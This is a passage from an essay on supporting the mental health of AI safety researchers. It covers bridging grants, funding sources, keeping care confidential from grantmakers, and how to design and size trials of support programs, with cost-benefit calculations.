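Extensions cover part of the gap between a program and a job. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now continue for another 6 to 12 months, although in 2024 fellows had to win an outside grant first. Selected Generator residents could continue for three months with their stipend, office and housing. The residency aims to place most of its job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the program's end. Even if it meets that target, some of them could spend most of a year without a salary.

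A bridging grant would pay living costs for two or three months between posts and require no research in return. At $5,000 a month, a $300,000 fund could support 30 people for two months each. The application should take ten minutes, because people who have just finished one competition will struggle with another. If too many apply, a lottery among eligible applicants would be fairer than requiring them to prove how exhausted they are.

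Temporary funding won't help someone who has no realistic prospect of a job in the field. They may need career advice, including honest advice about jobs elsewhere, more than another two months of applying.

### Mistaking illness for poor discipline

People without an employer may not realize that they are ill. *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, November 30, 2026) describes many years of depressive feelings, suicidal thoughts and low self-esteem, during which the author repeatedly mistook signs of illness for failures of discipline or productivity. The author was early in their career and trying to enter AI safety from a region with limited access to its networks.

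Someone who works alone can easily mistake depression for laziness. Depression makes it hard to concentrate, so they get less done, and they have no manager who might notice the change. If they decide they are lazy, they may set a stricter schedule, cut their sleep to keep to it, and get even less done. Makataomu adds that culture can make problems harder to recognize. Believing that advanced AI is coming soon can also make care seem like a poor use of time, and this belief was one reason makataomu put off writing the account for about six months.

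A useful rule is to stop treating the problem as a lack of discipline if low mood has been present on most days for two weeks, or if a stricter schedule has failed twice. Anyone with suicidal thoughts should contact a crisis service or doctor straight away. For other problems, someone far from the hubs can start with a local doctor, who can also check for physical causes of exhaustion. They can also use online help, such as the free CBT Lab.

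Programs already receive applications from some of these people, and could support them by including a short page of mental health resources in every rejection email, with crisis lines for more countries than just the US and UK.

### What doctoral students add

Doctoral students are the group most similar to people without an employer that researchers have studied on a large scale. They have temporary positions, work on projects that can fail, and depend heavily on one senior person's opinion. In *Nature*'s 2019 survey of 6,320 doctoral students, 49% reported a culture of long hours at their university. A meta-analysis of nine studies with 15,626 PhD students found depression symptoms in about a quarter of them.

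That review measured how many students were unwell and did not test ways to help them. The people in the forum discussion who wanted AI safety to adopt universities' remedies didn't cite any trials of those remedies. High rates of distress justify offering help to fellows, but they don't show which kinds of help work.

The trials of group coaching in medical training are more useful, although their results are mixed. Coaching reduced exhaustion among residents but did not reduce burnout among medical students, so a fellowship that offers it should treat it as a reasonable experiment.

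Timing also limits what fellowships can borrow from universities. A doctoral student can wait a month for a counselor and still have years left, but the same wait would take up almost half of a ten-week fellowship. Even the CBT Lab, at 12 weeks, would run longer than that fellowship. Fellowships should choose support that fellows can start in the first week and continue from another city after they leave.

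### Who pays

The August 2026 post that started the forum discussion suggested Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a funder for mental health projects. Its funding call is open to individuals and organizations, has no deadline, and covers groups, events, shared offices and "supporting people doing this work". The call doesn't mention mental health, but a peer group for AI safety workers fits the description fairly well. Therapy for an individual researcher fits less well because the call isn't primarily for direct research, so that cost belongs in the researcher's own project grant.

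The EA Infrastructure Fund has a clearer record in this area. It paid for the Mental Health Navigator's manager in 2021, and Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead said in August 2026 that the fund's current support allowed the organization to offer its programs for free. The Mental Health Funding Circle, a group of donors who support mental health projects, is another possible funder. Applicants should first ask whether its current round covers support for a professional community, since a charity treating depression in a poor country could make a much stronger case on need.

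Funders may prefer one large application to many small ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and they already lack time for promising projects. If an organization applies once for a shared therapy or bridging fund, grantmakers don't have to judge 30 separate requests.

### When the helper also judges

Someone who needs care may have to ask the people who decide on their next grant or fellowship. They can't easily find another funder, because Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. A grantmaker who learns about a breakdown may try to ignore it but still hesitate to approve a two-year grant. Fellows face the same risk if their research manager helps choose who gets an extension.

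A funder can protect people's privacy by paying for care without learning who uses it. This is better than refusing the funder's money, which would also protect privacy but leave many people without care. The funder can buy a block of sessions from an outside provider, who checks eligibility against a list of all current grantees and sends an invoice with no names. The provider should report totals only once a year, and only if the group is large enough to hide individuals.

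Funders should also include the same therapy allowance in every grant. If applicants have to request it, the request suggests that something is wrong, and those most worried about their chances will leave it out.

In fellowships, too, wellbeing staff and community contacts should take no part in selection, extensions or references, and the program should tell fellows this before they arrive. A research manager who does take part in these decisions can still help with workload, but should tell fellows about that role at their first meeting. Fellows can then ask the manager for a later deadline without explaining why, and discuss the reasons with someone who has no say in those decisions.

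## Testing whether support works and what it is worth

A funder who pays for therapy sessions or places in a group will want to know whether people are better off than they would have been without that support. Most programs in and around AI safety can report only how their participants changed. Funders could learn much more from better-designed evaluations, although the field is too small to answer some questions.

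### Choosing outcomes

The evaluator should pick one main outcome before anyone enrolls. If a program does nothing and the evaluator tests it on five unrelated outcomes, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The evaluator can still record the other four outcomes, but shouldn't present one that improved as if it had been the main outcome from the start.

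| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | Work-related exhaustion on the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory | People know whether they got the program, which can color their answers |
| Symptoms | PHQ-8 and GAD-7 | People with mild symptoms have little room to improve |
| Sick days | Payroll records | Grantees have none, and staff may take more leave once they feel safe asking for it |
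| Staying in the job a year later | A short message to everyone who enrolled | Few people leave, and some are right to |
| Quality of work | An outside expert grades samples without knowing who wrote them | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

Burnout is the natural main outcome for a program aimed at exhausted staff, as the PHQ-8 score would be for one aimed at low mood. An evaluator who records departures should also ask why people left, since quitting a job that was making someone ill may be a success for the program.

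Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for any of these. People can like the facilitator and still sleep badly, and those who disliked the program have often left before the final survey. The scores are useful, though, for identifying a bad time slot or a struggling facilitator.

Self-rated productivity is a weak measure because people can badly misjudge how fast they work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned whether 16 software developers could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. METR (2026), the nonprofit that ran the trial, reported in February that newer tools probably do speed developers up, but it still considers developers' own estimates quite unreliable.

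AI also makes it harder to compare anyone's productivity before and after a program. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The typical answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If these answers are even roughly right, someone who joined a support group between those dates would have become much more productive even without the group. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been.

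### A waitlist trial of a group program

A 12-week program like the CBT Lab could run a trial as follows:

1. Staff screen applicants and send anyone in crisis straight to a clinician, outside the trial.
2. Everyone else fills in the questionnaires.
3. A computer assigns half of them to start now and half to start in 12 weeks.
4. People who are waiting get a list of therapists and may use any other help they like. The evaluator records what they use.
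5. In week 12, before the second half starts, everyone fills in the same questionnaires again.
6. The evaluator compares everyone assigned to start with everyone assigned to wait, including those who dropped out.

The fourth step makes the test fairer by comparing the program with usual care rather than a waitlist, since a funder usually wants to know what a program adds to the help people can already get. Cuijpers and colleagues compared 333 trials of therapy for depression and found an average effect size of 0.95 against a waitlist but 0.63 against usual care, probably because people on waitlists improved by only 0.37, while those with usual care improved by 0.64.

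Some people won't accept a 50% chance of having to wait, and they may be the ones the program would help most. METR's later study had a similar problem, because the developers and tasks missing from it may have been those for which AI saved the most time. The evaluator should therefore report how many eligible applicants refused to take part.

This design can't show whether the program helps people stay in their jobs for a year, because by then both groups have had it. If there are more applicants than places, the organizer can draw lots for places and follow those who miss out for a year while they use whatever other help they can find.

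### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each arm (the group starting now or the group waiting) is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect size the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the risk of finding a difference when the program does nothing. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, the chance of finding a real effect. Both are distances on the normal curve, measured in standard errors. The 2 appears because chance affects the averages of both arms.

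The formula gives the number of people who must answer the last questionnaire. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) explain that dividing this number by the share of participants expected to remain gives the number to recruit. With 15% dropout, the divisor is 0.85.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | Each arm at the end | Each arm at the start | Both arms at the start |
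|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 206 | 412 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 463 | 926 |

The CBT Lab's standard program took 218 people in three years, or about 73 a year. Everyone in a waitlist trial eventually gets a place, so a trial large enough to detect an effect size of 0.5 would fill about two years of places. Detecting an effect size of 0.3 would take nearly six years of places, or three and a half at the faster pace of 2025.

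It is safer to plan a trial for the smaller effect. After allowing for improvement without treatment, the CBT Lab's effect on depression may be only 0.2 to 0.3. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.5 has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3. If such a trial found no significant effect, a funder might wrongly conclude that the program didn't work.

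Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the number of participants needed, because some of the difference between people's final scores was already there at the start. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations then needs 112 people per arm at the end and 132 per arm at the start, or 264 starting in all. That is still more than the CBT Lab treated in three years, but two rounds the size of its 2025 round would come close.

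Groups push the number back up, because members of a good group may all improve together. The correction, called the design effect, is

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of people in a group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. With groups of five and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.2, so the arm that starts now should be about a fifth larger.

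Comparing the group with an app or workbook would require even more people. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites research showing that therapies look least effective when the comparison group also gets an active treatment. Naqvi and colleagues put typical differences between two active programs in education at 0.1 to 0.3. To detect a difference of 0.2, the trial would need 926 people, and the whole field has only 1,100 full-time equivalents.

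A new program with 24 participants can still usefully run a pilot to find out how many people agree to wait, how many fill in the last form and how widely their scores vary. It shouldn't use the pilot's result to predict the effect in a larger trial. With 12 people in each arm, a difference has to reach about *d* = 0.85 to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 0.3, any significant benefit in the pilot will be at least about 2.8 times the true effect. Several small programs could instead agree to use the same questionnaire at the same intervals, so that someone can combine their randomized results later.

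### Staggered rollout across organizations

A test of a new deadline policy has to randomize whole teams or organizations. In a staggered rollout, which researchers call a stepped wedge trial, they all make the change eventually, and a lottery decides when:

| Organizations | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Old policy | New policy | New policy | New policy |
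| C and D | Old policy | Old policy | New policy | New policy |
| E and F | Old policy | Old policy | Old policy | New policy |

*Prevention of low back pain and its consequences among nurses’ aides* describes a workplace trial in which 21 teams, with 594 participants in total, started the program in four groups, three months apart. The researchers staggered the start dates because employers are less committed to a study that leaves some staff with nothing, and because the teams could not all have started at once.

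*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) argues that the design is easiest to justify when an employer is going to introduce a change in stages anyway. If the main aim is research, there has to be real doubt about whether the change helps, because otherwise there is no good reason to make some people wait for it.

The main danger is confusing the policy's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose that average exhaustion in organizations A and B falls from 50 out of 100 before the policy to 49 after it, while in the other four organizations it rises from 50 to 54 during a spring when several companies release models. A and B are then 5 points better off than the others, even though their own average barely changed. An analysis usually combines the comparison over time with the comparison between organizations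 and adjusts for the date.

A phased rollout needs at least about six organizations to be worth trying. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* (Barker, D'Este and colleagues, 2017) recommends at least two organizations per step for a three-step rollout. In its simulations of rollouts with yes-or-no outcomes, every analysis method gave biased results when it ignored a real trend over time, and none of the common methods was reliable with only three organizations.

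That minimum protects against false results but doesn't provide enough people to detect a modest benefit. For a simpler trial in which half the organizations change and half don't, the design effect for nine staff and an ICC of 0.05 is 1 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.4. To detect the effect of 0.45 that Panagioti and colleagues found for changes to physicians' jobs, the trial would need

15.7 ÷ 0.45² ≈ 78 people per arm  
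78 × 1.4 ≈ 110 people per arm, or 13 organizations

That makes 26 organizations in all, before allowing for dropout. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take 56, but the 2025 count found fewer than 70 active technical organizations. A staggered rollout sometimes needs fewer, mainly when organizations are large or differ a lot from each other.

Departures are a bad main outcome for such a small rollout. If 10% of staff leave each year, six organizations with 54 staff in total will lose about five people, so two people leaving for unrelated reasons could change the result. *Divergent confidence intervals among pre-specified analyses in the HiSTORIC stepped wedge trial* describes a trial in which rare events and a small number of sites helped produce conflicting results, and urges caution with fewer than 20 sites.

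A large employer could randomize teams or offices instead. *Efficacy of a Workplace Intervention Program With Web-Based Online and Offline Modalities* reports a trial that randomized office sites at six large companies. But teams in the same building talk to each other, so a team on the old policy may quietly adopt the new one.

Manager training has an advantage here, because staff don't need to know whether their manager has taken the course. *Pilot study of a cluster randomised trial* kept this from employees at a British mental health trust. But it had only one service in the comparison group, so anything unusual about that service could have looked like an effect of the training. It also left out people whose fixed-term contracts would end during the study, which would exclude much of the AI safety workforce.

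### Is the field losing 6 to 7% of its output?

The writer of the August 2026 post that started the forum discussion about mental health asked Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to estimate how much of the field's total output is lost to distress. It estimated 6 to 7%, with an 80% interval of about 3 to 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning, but found the figure fairly plausible and guessed that the real loss was larger.

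Applied to the 2025 staff count, the estimate gives

1,100 × 6% = 66 person-years a year  
1,100 × 7% = 77 person-years a year

The ends of the interval give 33 and 143. For comparison, the 2025 count estimated that 50 people did technical safety work at AISI.

These numbers are less solid than they look. One way to get a similar percentage is to start with the 52% of people in Greenberg's survey who said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. If each of them loses an eighth of their output, the total loss is 52% × 12.5% = 6.5%. But nobody has measured the loss per person. If it were 6%, the total would be about 3%, and if it were 25%, the total would be 13%, so changing this one guess can produce any value in the interval.

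| Input | Where it comes from | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people affected | A survey of about 80 volunteers across several causes | People in distress may have been likelier to answer |
| Output each of them loses | A guess | Self-ratings are unreliable, and no one has checked finished work |
| Number of staff | Guesses for each organization in 2025 | The true total could be 50 to 100% higher, and the count leaves out many fellows and grantees |

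If the true staff count is 50 to 100% higher than the one used here, a loss of 6 to 7% comes to between 99 and 154 person-years. An 80% interval should have an 80% chance of containing the true value. We can check this for a forecaster with a long record of such intervals, but the interval here is another guess.

Even an accurate figure for the total loss wouldn't show how much of it a program could recover. Suppose that a program reaches 110 people, each of whom is losing an eighth of their output, and wins back a quarter of that:

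110 × 12.5% × 25% ≈ 3.4 person-years

This is about 5% of the headline figure, though still a good return if the program costs $1,000 a person. The post's other guess is that the field should pay millions of dollars, or perhaps tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point. One point is 11 person-years, worth $2.2 million a year at an invented cost of $200,000 per person-year. To justify $10 million a year, each person-year would have to be worth about $900,000.

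One reply on the forum questioned the estimate's baseline, which seems to be the same people working just as hard without the strain. The belief that AI could go catastrophically wrong and that too few people are working on the problem makes people change careers and work hard, but it also makes them anxious. If the same belief causes both the effort and the strain, a calmer field might also be less driven.

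The objection is a good reason not to treat the full 6 to 7% as recoverable, but it is a weaker argument against support, and the person who raised it agreed with most of the proposed remedies. If the stakes cause effort and strain separately, better sleep or a clearer deadline can reduce the strain without changing the person's reasons for working. In that case, only a program that persuaded people the stakes were low would reduce both. If fear itself keeps some people working, however, support could reduce their effort. A trial could check this by recording hours and quality of work along with exhaustion.

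### When a $1,000 program pays for itself

The simplest calculation asks how much extra work a participant has to do to cover the price. The salaries below are invented, and the table assumes 2,000 working hours a year and values an hour of work at what the employer pays for it. The last column adds 50 hours for taking part, roughly what the CBT Lab requires:

break-even hours = hours spent on the program + (price ÷ hourly pay)

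| Salary | Hourly pay | To cover the price alone | To cover the price and 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $30 | 33 hours (1.7% of a year) | 83 hours (4.2%) |
| $120,000 | $60 | 17 hours (0.8%) | 67 hours (3.3%) |
| $300,000 | $150 | 7 hours (0.3%) | 57 hours (2.8%) |

For the best-paid person, the participant's time costs $7,500 and the program costs $1,000. Negotiating the program's price down to $800 would save an employer only $200, while a 25-hour version would save much more if it worked as well.

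The weekly gain required depends on how long the benefit lasts. Someone earning $120,000 has to gain 67 hours, which is 1.3 hours a week over 50 working weeks. If the benefit disappears after 12 weeks, they have to gain 5.6 hours a week, about twice the extra time that CBT Lab participants reported working.

Only the gain over the comparison group counts. If participants do the equivalent of 100 more hours of work in a year and people on the waitlist do 60 more, the program added 40 hours per participant, less than the 67 it needed to break even. The gain doesn't have to be spread evenly. If four participants out of five get nothing from the program, the fifth has to gain 335 hours, or a little over eight weeks, which is what preventing one long sick leave would save.

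Keeping people in their jobs may be worth more than extra hours. Suppose that replacing someone costs $50,000, another invented figure, and ignore participants' time. A $1,000 program then pays for itself if it prevents one departure for every 50 people who take part, for example by raising the share who stay for a year from 80% to 82%. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the number needed in each arm is

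*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. To detect a rise from 80% to 82%, each arm would need about 6,000 people, so the trial would need roughly eleven times as many people as the field has. Even a rise to 85% would take about 900 per arm.

A cheap program can therefore be well worth its price even if no one in AI safety can ever prove it by counting who stays. Funders shouldn't demand that proof for a $1,000 program. They can ask for a trial that measures exhaustion or depression and accept some uncertainty about the financial return. A $23,000 sabbatical or a permanent cut in hours has to produce a much larger benefit to pay for itself, so funders should examine it more closely.

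### Care that doesn't have to pay for itself

Allocating support strictly by the break-even table would favor the people with the highest salaries. A researcher on $300,000 repays the price of the program in seven hours, while an office assistant on $60,000 takes 33, even if both are equally exhausted. Someone whose contract ends next month would get nothing, because a different employer would benefit from their recovery. Most people would find this unfair, which suggests that output isn't the only reason to help.

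The argument from duty is that employers create the risk and benefit from the work, so they owe protection and help to anyone the work harms. They set the deadlines, choose the managers and decide who reads the abusive material. In the same way, a factory owner owes workers a guard on a dangerous machine, whether or not an uninjured worker would produce enough to pay for it. The law in many countries is similar, at least on assessing risks and making adjustments.

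Donors who want to reduce the risk from AI are paying for people to do that work, and looking after those people is part of what it costs, like rent or insurance. A nonprofit director might object that each therapy session takes money from research, but an organization that can afford nine staff only by neglecting them can really afford only eight.

The duty is weaker for groups that are less directly linked to the harm. A funder doesn't set a grantee's hours, but it sets deadlines and decides whether the grant covers sick leave, so it owes the grantee at least terms they can meet without becoming ill. A community that encourages students to devote their careers to AI safety and then rejects nearly all of them probably owes them an honest estimate of their chances and a page of mental health resources, but not a year of therapy.

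Employers have a duty to help their staff, but that duty doesn't determine how much to spend or on what. A director with $7,200 who has to choose between therapy for three people and group places for seven should compare the cost and likely benefit of each. An employer also can't meet the duty by buying something that doesn't work. If staff are still exhausted a year after their company bought them a meditation app, the company still owes them help.
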